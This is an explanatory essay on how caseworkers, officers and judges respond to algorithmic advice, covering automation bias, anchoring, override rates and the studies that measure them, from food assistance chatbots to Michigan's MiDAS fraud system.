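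Another officer rejects the suggestion and writes down four hours, but would have written two without the tool. This is *anchoring*, in which a suggested value pulls a person's own estimate towards it. An agency that counts overrides (decisions in which the officer departs from the tool's output) would record this as independent judgement. Researchers can detect anchoring by giving officers different suggestions for the same file:

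pull = (average answer after the high suggestion − average answer after the low one) / (high suggestion − low suggestion)

Suppose officers who see a suggestion of six hours settle on 4.5 hours on average, and officers who see a suggestion of two hours settle on 3.5. Their averages differ by one hour and the suggestions differ by four, so the pull is 1/4, or 25%. It would be zero if everyone ignored the suggestion and 100% if everyone copied it.

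In selective adherence, whether an officer follows the tool's advice depends on whom the advice concerns. He might accept a suggestion of "six hours" for a claimant he already suspects of exaggerating, but check the file when the tool suggests the same for someone he believes.

*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in a series of experiments that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

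| Tendency | What researchers vary | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Whether wrong advice appears beside evidence against it | People make the error more often when they see the advice |
| Anchoring | The suggested value | Answers move towards the suggestion, even when people reject it |
| Selective adherence | Whether the advice fits a stereotype or prior belief | People follow it more when it fits |
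| Algorithm aversion | Whether identical advice comes from software or a person | People follow it less when it comes from software |

These tests need different comparison groups, so an experiment that can detect one tendency may be unable to detect another.

### When advice makes decisions more accurate

An officer's accuracy with a tool depends on three numbers:

accuracy with the tool = ac + (1 − a)w

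The officer's overall accuracy is ac + (1 − a)w, where a is how often the tool is right, c is the officer's accuracy when the tool is right, and w is the officer's accuracy when the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases, and the officer decides correctly in 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. The officer's overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%.

If the officer would have got 80% right without the tool, that is a clear improvement. But it hides a large loss for some applicants, as 1,000 cases show:

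| | Tool right | Tool wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions without the tool | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Correct decisions with the tool | 855 | 20 | 875 |

When the tool is wrong, the officer's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. At least 60 people get the wrong decision when the officer alone would have decided their cases correctly.

The officer's unaided accuracy is set at 80% in both columns of the table, but tools may make mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. If the officer would have got only 40 of those 100 cases right without the tool, the tool causes 20 more errors, rather than 60.

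The formula also gives the accuracy a tool needs before it helps at all. If u is the officer's unaided accuracy, and is the same whether or not the tool is right, the tool improves decisions on average when:

a > (u − w) / (c − w)

In this example the threshold is 0.6/0.75, or 80%. A tool that was right 75% of the time would make this officer less accurate if the officer trusted it just as much.

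An officer who accepted every suggestion would be right 90% of the time. Exercising judgement lowers this to 87.5%, because the officer corrects 20 of the tool's errors but rejects 45 correct suggestions. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily make a tool's output more accurate, though the review may still be worthwhile, since wrongly refusing a disability claim may do much more harm than wrongly granting one.

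### The food assistance experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance, but government officers decide the applications.

The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's food assistance rules. They based the topics on errors that auditors had found in real cases, used a language model to draft the questions, and had at least two experts verify each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for an older client on Social Security, but no for a working-age adult without a disability.

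Each caseworker answered 45 questions from the benchmark. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without suggestions and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They chose these suggestions in advance, which let them vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% (21 of 45 suggestions wrong) to 100%.

Without suggestions from a chatbot, caseworkers answered an average of 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were meant to be hard, and guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Caseworkers' average accuracy was 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% right), 73% with the middle group (80% to 93%) and 76% with the most accurate (96% to 100%).

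Even the weakest group of chatbots therefore helped on average. But these averages combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. To separate the two effects, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The last column below shows the accuracy above which a chatbot would help, calculated by applying the formula to their results.

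| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

A chatbot that was right 70% of the time at every level of difficulty would help caseworkers with hard questions but make them less accurate on easy ones. Caseworkers usually know the answer to an easy question, so a correct suggestion adds little, while a wrong one can do a lot of damage. The accuracy a chatbot would need to help with easy questions is a rough estimate, because there were only four of them.

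The easy questions also provide the best evidence of automation bias in this experiment. Three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got them right, so many of those who followed a wrong suggestion probably knew enough to doubt it. On the hard questions, following the chatbot may have been sensible for someone who had no better information.

### Why good suggestions went unused

Caseworkers with the best chatbots answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, but they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than the harm from wrong suggestions, given how accurate chatbots may become.

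Both problems seem to arise because caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and agreement didn't differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Caseworkers who had agreed more often with earlier suggestions were also more likely to agree with the next one. A general tendency to accept or resist suggestions leads people to accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones.

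Telling caseworkers to trust the chatbot either more or less would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. They need a way to check individual answers, such as a quotation from the relevant rule, though Gosciak and colleagues point out that such checks help only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to do them.

Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers they had. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, although their scores did not differ significantly from the others'. Caseworkers were also asked not to look anything up, whereas in an office they can open the policy manual if they doubt an answer. But they spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with suggestions and 38 without, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have saved them time that they could use for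 checking.

The results may also differ for the officers who decide applications. Gosciak and colleagues note that these officers have more training in the food assistance rules and handle fewer programmes. More of the questions would therefore be easy for them, and easy questions are where a chatbot can improve accuracy least and reduce it most. But officers who know the rules well may also be more willing to reject a wrong answer. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

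### A chatbot that caseworkers could ignore

The experiment put a suggestion beside every question, but in real work caseworkers have to decide whether to ask a chatbot for one. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use fell over time.

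Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports the reasons caseworkers gave in interviews during the pilot for not using the chatbot. Some needed it so rarely that they forgot it existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, preferred official websites, wanted local information that it lacked, or worried that its rules were out of date.

Low use limits the benefit of even an excellent chatbot. The best ones in the experiment raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. If caseworkers consulted such a chatbot on only one question in three, and it helped equally on every question, the average gain would be 9 points. The gain would be larger if they saved it for hard questions, and smaller if they used it mainly when they had time to spare or didn't realise when they were wrong.

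Chen and colleagues say that the chatbot improves accuracy by "an average of 40%". This appears to be a relative increase taken from the experiment, not the pilot. Average accuracy in the experiment rose from 49% to 70%, or 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also say that newer staff benefit most, but Gosciak and colleagues found only a weak association between experience and improvement. Chen's team included Nava staff and several of the researchers who ran the experiment, so the two accounts are not independent.

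Use of the other tools in this field is less likely to fall, because their labels and risk ratings appear on the screen automatically, while an officer has to remember to open a chatbot.

### The three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, studied whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants made hypothetical decisions about the employment of school teachers in the Netherlands, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence they had. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

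In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, produced the same result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

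A later version of the paper added a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They again showed no sign of extra deference to the algorithm, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently drawn attention to discrimination by public authorities, had made civil servants more careful. That is plausible, but the earlier experiments also used different participants. Civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than those participants, or more aware of what researchers were looking for.

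Every participant received a prediction, so the experiments can't show what people would have decided without one. The finding on algorithms is therefore not evidence that advice has little influence. Suppose 50% of participants reject a teacher after a negative prediction, whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert. If 20% would have rejected the teacher without a prediction, the advice has raised the rejection rate by 30 percentage points in both groups. If 50% would have rejected the teacher without one, the advice has had no effect. The difference between algorithm and expert is zero in both cases.

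To know how a tool changes decisions, an agency has to compare officers who receive its advice with officers who receive none, because the software usually isn't replacing an expert who gave the same advice on every case. Before the UK visa tool, for example, officers had no adviser predicting which applicants would break the rules.

Because the experiment had no group without advice, the finding on ethnicity also has two possible explanations. Participants may have followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype (selective adherence), or they may have judged minority teachers more harshly regardless of the advice. A group without advice would distinguish the two, because the advice would have a larger effect for minority teachers only if adherence was selective.

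### Human reviewers and discriminatory advice

For an experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details such as age, education, gender and nationality, and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much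 the applicant had returned.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that left out those two characteristics. The researchers told the professionals who received advice which model it came from, and warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

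The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without advice, they favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, but with the generic model they discriminated against women instead. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias over nationality.

These changes occurred even though the professionals made little use of the advice. When a model rated one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, from either model.

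Advice that people often reject can still change the overall result. In an invented example, reviewers without a tool choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one woman and one man. They then get a tool that always recommends the man, and it changes their choice in 50 pairs, so they choose the woman in 470. They have overridden the tool 47% of the time, but a small preference for women has become a small preference for men. Similarly, the UK visa tool's ratings may have affected officers who often departed from them.

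Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They have good evidence that people gave the advice too little weight, but they didn't test the same advice from a human expert, so the professionals might have been just as reluctant to take a colleague's recommendation. The experiment can show that advice influenced people but not whether they treated software differently, while the reverse is true of the Dutch experiments.

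The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when its advice matched those preferences. Another of their results makes this less certain. Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they used either model or no model. The professionals were still biased when they had advice, but there is little sign that the advice made them more so.

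The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded more broadly that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for hiring and lending choices like these. Officers deciding benefit applications must apply legal tests and justify refusals, which might make them more resistant to a discriminatory recommendation. But they might be less resistant if the tool doesn't show that it uses nationality.

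### What short, low-stakes tasks cannot show

The participants in these experiments spent a short time on invented or simplified cases, and no applicant lost a benefit because of a mistake. The experiments could therefore overstate how much people rely on advice. A review of earlier studies, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found that evidence of automation bias was generally weaker when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. The bias was more common among online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, such as people paid to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

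Short experiments could make people look more careful than they would be at work. Someone who sees 45 suggestions in one sitting may stay alert, but an officer who has seen 5,000, nearly all of them right, has learned that checking rarely finds a mistake. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that automation bias could become more common as civil servants get used to algorithms. Officers could instead remember one embarrassing mistake and stop trusting the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people encounter an algorithm many times.

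Rare errors are hard to study. If a tool is right 98% of the time, a set of 45 suggestions will contain fewer than one error on average, and a set of 12 will usually contain none. Observing how officers handle 100 errors would take about 5,000 decisions. Researchers can make the tool wrong more often, as Gosciak and colleagues did, but participants may then become more suspicious of it than they would be of the real tool. In that experiment, caseworkers' agreement with the chatbot didn't vary noticeably with its accuracy, which suggests that added suspicion wasn't a serious problem. However, nobody told them which suggestions had been wrong, so they had little chance to learn how accurate it was.

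How people use advice may also depend on how researchers assign it to cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to an algorithm as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with advice. If judges respond differently when every case comes with advice, a trial that provides it on only half may not predict the effects of a full rollout.

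Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running experiments in working agencies, as *Better Together?* (2025) did in child protection. Field experiments can include real consequences, real workloads and months of exposure to the tool. But agencies would still need a way to identify wrong decisions, because a decision that looks acceptable on file may be wrong if nobody collected the relevant evidence.

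In the experiments, all the evidence was already on the screen. An officer deciding a disability claim can also order an examination or write to a doctor, and a tool's suggestion may make either step seem unnecessary. An experiment with a fixed file can measure how officers weigh the evidence they have, but not whether the tool leads them to gather less of it.

The food assistance questions also had verified answers, so the researchers could count the correct responses. No verified answer exists for how long the warehouse worker can stand. Researchers could still give officers different suggestions for her file and measure how much their assessments changed. That would show how much the tool influenced the officers, but not whether it made their assessments more accurate.

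## How workload, defaults and supervision affect overrides

An agency that wants to know whether its officers use their own judgment will probably look first at the override rate. This rate is easy to collect if the software already stores both the suggestion and the decision, but it is hard to interpret.

Suppose three offices each decide 1,000 claims with a tool's help. In each office, officers override the tool 20 times, always correctly.

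| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong suggestions that officers notice | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 2%. Office A has an excellent tool. Office B has a poor one, and its officers defer to it. Office C uses the same poor tool, and its officers notice half of the errors, but they let 80 of those through because an override requires a written explanation and a manager's signature. Training officers to be more sceptical might help Office B, but Office C needs a simpler override procedure.

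A high override rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the tool is poor or that officers reject good advice, as the food assistance caseworkers often did in the chatbot experiment.

To tell these offices apart, an agency would need several other kinds of data:

| What to collect | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fresh decisions on a random sample of files, by reviewers who can't see the tool's output | How often the tool is wrong, and how many of its errors officers accept |
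| Decisions by similar officers who don't have the tool | Whether the tool changes what officers do |
| Which suggestions and documents officers open, and for how long | Whether they had a chance to notice an error |
| The time and approvals that an override takes, and how many officers start one and give up | Whether the procedure deters them |
| Changes that officers make to the facts entered in the tool | Departures that nobody counts as overrides |
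| Officers' reasons for overriding, and what happened afterwards | Whether they knew something that the tool didn't |

The sample in the first row must include cases where the officer followed the tool, because an agency that reviews only the overrides will miss the 180 wrong decisions in Office B.

Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from public employment services. Their caseworkers decide what help an unemployed person gets, such as training or job-search coaching, and about a third of OECD countries give them statistical predictions to use.

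### Poland's profiles

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A job-centre clerk entered some facts at registration and then conducted an interview on the computer. The clerk asked questions that sounded open but had to match each reply to a fixed list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The system then calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data. About 30% of people were assigned to the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

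Clerks saw the profile and could accept or refuse it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most didn't have time to consider the profile in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, adds that the rules made a profile difficult to change. Accepting the profile was quick, and clerks who did so could blame the computer if the profile turned out to be wrong.

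Trust probably doesn't explain why clerks accepted over 99% of profiles. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. The national audit office also found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Poland therefore looks more like Office B or C than Office A, although nobody has published a blind review of the profiles to show how many were wrong.

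The override rate may also understate how much clerks intervened. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some places staff might adjust a decision to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could have done this by choosing a different obstacle from the list of 22, which might have changed the profile without being recorded as an override. In many areas staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as only one part of a wider assessment, so the national average may describe few offices well.

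The unemployed person could do little to help the clerk spot a mistake. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers because it worried that people would manipulate the result. After the digital rights group Panoptykon won access to the questions and scoring rules, some people did use them that way. But hiding the answers also kept people from correcting a clerk who had recorded "lack of skills" instead of "caring for a parent". Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute the data used for profiling, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

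Officers also find it harder to override a tool when they must give reasons but don't know what the tool's output is based on. Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits (2023), in *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector*, examine this problem using Danish caseworkers' accounts of Asta, a tool that assesses risk among newly unemployed people. They argue that such tools put output before reasoning, and that automation bias and opaque algorithms can affect how caseworkers justify their decisions. A caseworker who doubts a "high risk" rating without knowing what produced it can describe the person's strengths, but can't say which of them the tool overlooked. Such accounts can help explain why caseworkers hesitate, but can't show how often the tool changes decisions.

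### Switzerland's predictions

A Swiss trial in 2005 measured how much a tool changed caseworkers' decisions. The tool predicted how each available programme would affect each jobseeker. Across 21 employment offices, researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to the predictions and 137 to work without them (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*).

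A caseworker who opened a client's page saw a list of programmes, each with the months of stable work the client could expect over the next year. In one example, the system predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a course on job search. It marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. Caseworkers could choose any option and faced no consequences for departing from the predictions.

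In the group with access, caseworkers' choices matched the system's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers and one of its green options for 29%. The researchers also calculated predictions for the other group's clients without showing them to anyone, and the choices in that group matched at the same rates.

Caseworkers seem to have chosen much as they would have without the tool's top recommendation. Without the second group, an agency might have concluded that they overrode the recommendation 88% of the time and were influenced by it the other 12%. Agreement with a tool is evidence of its influence only if officers agree with it more often than they would by coincidence.

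Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of jobseekers, and 15% of caseworkers never opened any, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who said beforehand that they didn't want to take part. Even when the researchers estimated the effect of opening a prediction, they found no clear change in which programmes people chose.

Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience or saw the system as a threat to their autonomy. Caseworkers may also have ignored predictions they believed because they had other goals for their clients. The system predicted employment within a year, and Swiss law gives most weight to a rapid return to work. But in an earlier survey, only 25% of caseworkers named rapid reintegration as their main goal for low-qualified clients, while 35% named long-term reintegration and 40% named improving the client's personal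 situation.

The researchers suggest paying caseworkers to follow the predictions during a pilot. This would be a reasonable way to test whether the predictions help people find work, which the Swiss trial couldn't do because hardly any caseworkers acted on them. But if caseworkers were paid to agree with the predictions, their agreement would no longer show what they thought of the advice.

Polish clerks almost never departed from the profile their tool calculated, which applied unless they refused it. Swiss caseworkers almost never used their tool's prediction, which had no effect unless they looked it up. Both groups did what took the least effort. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the contrast was due to the default. It does suggest that an agency should be slow to attribute an override rate to its officers' attitudes.

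### When officers have to save their overrides

Supervision and workload can discourage overrides even where the rules allow them freely. Officers using the UK's colour-coded visa tool had only about six minutes for each application, and managers checked decisions that went against the colour. If justifying an override took twelve minutes, the officer would have time for two fewer applications. Five overrides would take an hour, so the officer might reasonably reserve them for the worst mistakes.

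Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A caseworker has a limited number of overrides, k, to use over a series of decisions. In each case she sees how much good an override would do, which the model calls Δ, and overrides only if:

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of decisions left, including this one, and V is the total benefit she can expect from the decisions after it. The right-hand side is therefore what she would lose later by having one fewer override.

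Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. In half of all cases the standard recommendation is already best, so an override would gain nothing. In a quarter it would gain 4 units of benefit, and in the remaining quarter 16. If she saves her override for the last case, she can expect to gain 5 units (a quarter of 4 plus a quarter of 16). So if overriding the first case would gain only 4, she should follow the recommendation even though she knows it is wrong, and her record would look to the agency like agreement.

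Doubling the gain from every override would also double the value of waiting, so the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, the rate of overriding depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their scale. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, the best strategy is to save them for the cases where they would prevent one. The caseworker has less reason to wait, and should use overrides more evenly, if they all help by similar amounts. Two offices could therefore have different override patterns even if their tools were equally accurate and their officers equally independent.

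The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or the scarcer transitional housing. These caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict the usual placement, and counted every placement that differed from its prediction as an override. Some of those differences may reflect poor predictions, because the 34 characteristics can't cover everything the caseworkers considered.

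Caseworkers' choices were associated with vacancies. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker chose a shelter instead were 19% lower for every 4.4 additional households that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher for every 5.7 additional households that had left a shelter. Overrides of all kinds were also more common on Mondays and less common at weekends.

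Both patterns are compatible with caseworkers saving up their overrides, but neither is strong evidence that they do. A caseworker can't place a family in transitional housing that is full. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the link with vacancies could simply mean that discretion responds to scarcity, and that weekend staffing could explain the Monday pattern. The vacancy results also transfer poorly to benefits such as disability payments, which don't have a fixed number of places. Officers who decide those claims are more likely to be short of time or a supervisor's patience, and the study measured neither.

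### What departures achieved in Sweden

Data from the Swedish employment service provide better evidence on whether overrides help. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. A tool predicted each person's chance of finding work, and the caseworker saw only the resulting recommendation: independent job search, job-search assistance from a private provider, or more intensive support.

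Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone job-search assistance that the tool hadn't recommended. If the tool recommended this assistance and they chose something else, they only had to record a reason. Otherwise they were free to decide.

Overall, caseworkers departed from the tool's choice between independent search and a programme in 13.5% of cases. They departed from about 9% of recommendations to search independently but 54% of recommendations for a programme. The 54% may be partly due to how Rambjer measured decisions. The records didn't state them directly, so in most cases she treated people who started no programme within three months as searching independently. A late course start could therefore count as an override.

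The tool and the service's goals also didn't fully coincide. The tool identified people who would struggle to find work alone, but the service also wanted to raise employment overall, and the neediest people may not be those whom a programme helps most. Rambjer expresses the choice as a weighted sum:

priority for a programme = α × (risk of staying unemployed) + (1 − α) × (gain from the programme)

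Suppose Anna has a 30% chance of finding work alone and 35% with a programme, while Björn has a 50% chance alone and 70% with one. The tool would put Anna first because her risk is higher. But the programme raises Björn's chance by 20 percentage points and Anna's by only 5, so he has the higher priority if α is below about 0.43. A caseworker who sent Björn to the programme would be overriding the tool for a good reason.

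To find out whether caseworkers did this, Rambjer had to estimate what would have happened if they had followed the tool. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a person sent to a programme would have done without it. However, jobseekers booked meeting times without knowing which caseworker they would see, so different caseworkers saw similar mixtures of people. Rambjer estimated the missing outcomes from differences in how often caseworkers assigned programmes.

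She found that when caseworkers departed from the tool's ranking, they targeted need less well than the tool did. If caseworkers send the neediest people to programmes, those left to search alone should find work fairly easily. The employment rate among those left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's ranking, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. The tool itself was only modestly accurate, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Caseworkers still seem to have done slightly better than random assignment. One sentence in the paper puts them half a percentage point below it, but the paper's table and other figures imply half a point above.

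The caseworkers' departures from the tool didn't raise employment either. Compared with always following the tool, departing from it at the average rate lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. People on a course often have less time to look for work, and some training helps only later, so the caseworkers' decisions might look better over a longer follow-up.

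Some caseworkers clearly did know things that the tool didn't. When they left someone to search alone despite a recommendation for job-search assistance, their recorded reasons can be compared with what happened next:

| Reason for the departure | People | Employment rate compared with the estimated average for all jobseekers |
|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or a job about to start | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
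| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already had help from an employer-and-union body | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sat on the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

The first two groups did well, as the caseworkers expected. The decisions about the next two probably followed from the service's guidelines, which made these people ineligible for a programme, rather than from bad predictions. Judging overrides only by employment would count applying the guidelines as a mistake. In the last group, caseworkers accepted the jobseeker's wishes when they could have insisted, and the result was poor. The comparison is rough because most people recommended for this assistance had been unemployed for at least six months and may have had different prospects from the average jobseeker.

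Rambjer's most plausible explanation for the overall result is that caseworkers tried to pick people who would benefit from a programme but misjudged who would. Inconsistent decisions and the guidelines could also explain part of the result. So the departures contained some private information, but too little to outweigh the errors on the outcomes she could measure.

The tool recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap to 15% and 13%, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. As caseworkers overrode the tool more often, employment within six months fell among Swedish-born people but did not clearly change among immigrants. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much the service values equal access to programmes over short-term employment.

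The service replaced the tool in April 2023. Caseworkers no longer need approval for any departure, and they can see which factors contributed most to a prediction. The new tool is also more accurate, at about 75%. If the override rate has changed since then, any of these three changes could be the cause.

### Why overrides helped in child protection and often hurt in bail

Two American settings offer evidence that benefit studies lack. One is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show them some incorrect scores, and researchers could later work out the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even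 when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared four years of workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation from 20% to 9%, though their effect on accuracy was less clear. In interviews, they described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

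Bail judges, who decide whether to release a defendant before trial, did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) estimated whether the judges' overrides improved on an algorithm's predictions of misconduct, using the method that Rambjer later borrowed. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10%, who beat the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case.

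The studies asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they appear to. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers noticed when a score was faulty, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could improve on an algorithm that was working normally. The same person could do the first but not the second. A hotline worker who has just heard a caller describe an injured child has good reason to doubt a very low score. But when the score is only slightly too low, the worker may hear nothing that reveals the error, and an override is more likely to replace a good estimate with a worse one.

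Officers deciding benefit applications may resemble the hotline workers when they have interviewed the applicant or read evidence that the software missed. An officer who overrides a tool because of one vivid detail in a file may be more like the average judge. These comparisons are guesses, because the decisions differ. Researchers can check a prediction about a released defendant against whether the defendant turns up in court. But if an officer rejects the warehouse worker's disability claim and she later takes a job, that doesn't show whether the officer was right. She may have been fit for work, or she may be working in pain because she has no other income.

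## When advice decides the case in practice

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that could record a finding of fraud without an officer looking at the case. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could find that the person had lied. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and some people faced fines as high as $100,000, as Magesh and colleagues note.

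The system itself created some of the differences, because it could spread a person's pay evenly over a three-month quarter. For example, a man might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose his job and truthfully claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging would put his pay at $500 a week, so he would seem to have hidden $500 in every week he claimed.

Magesh and colleagues count more than 20,000 false accusations, while Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, counts roughly 40,000 people whom the system accused. The gap probably reflects two stages of the state's review. The state first reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings, of which 93% were wrong. It later reviewed 40,195 findings and found that 85% of them, or about 34,000, were false.

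The state also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which a person had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. That is about half the error rate of the fully automated findings, which suggests that people helped, although the agency didn't assign cases at random and the ones people handled may have been different. Nearly 10,000 people were still falsely accused of fraud in cases that involved an official.

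### The case for a human decision-maker

The first argument for keeping a person in charge is legal responsibility. A statute normally gives an official the power to decide, and the official must apply the statute, give reasons and answer for the result on appeal. An official can also explain why she believed one witness over another. No one can get that explanation from MiDAS, and the engineers who built it never considered the individual claim.

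A person can also consider circumstances that the designers didn't expect. Fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which a mismatch between two sets of records doesn't show. An officer could have telephoned the man in the example and learned in a minute when his job ended.

The third argument is that people correct mistakes. The child protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. A person making the decision can also catch an error before it does any harm, while an appeal usually comes too late for that. Michigan allowed appeals, but people who never saw the questionnaire might never see the finding either, and could first hear of it when the state took their tax refund.

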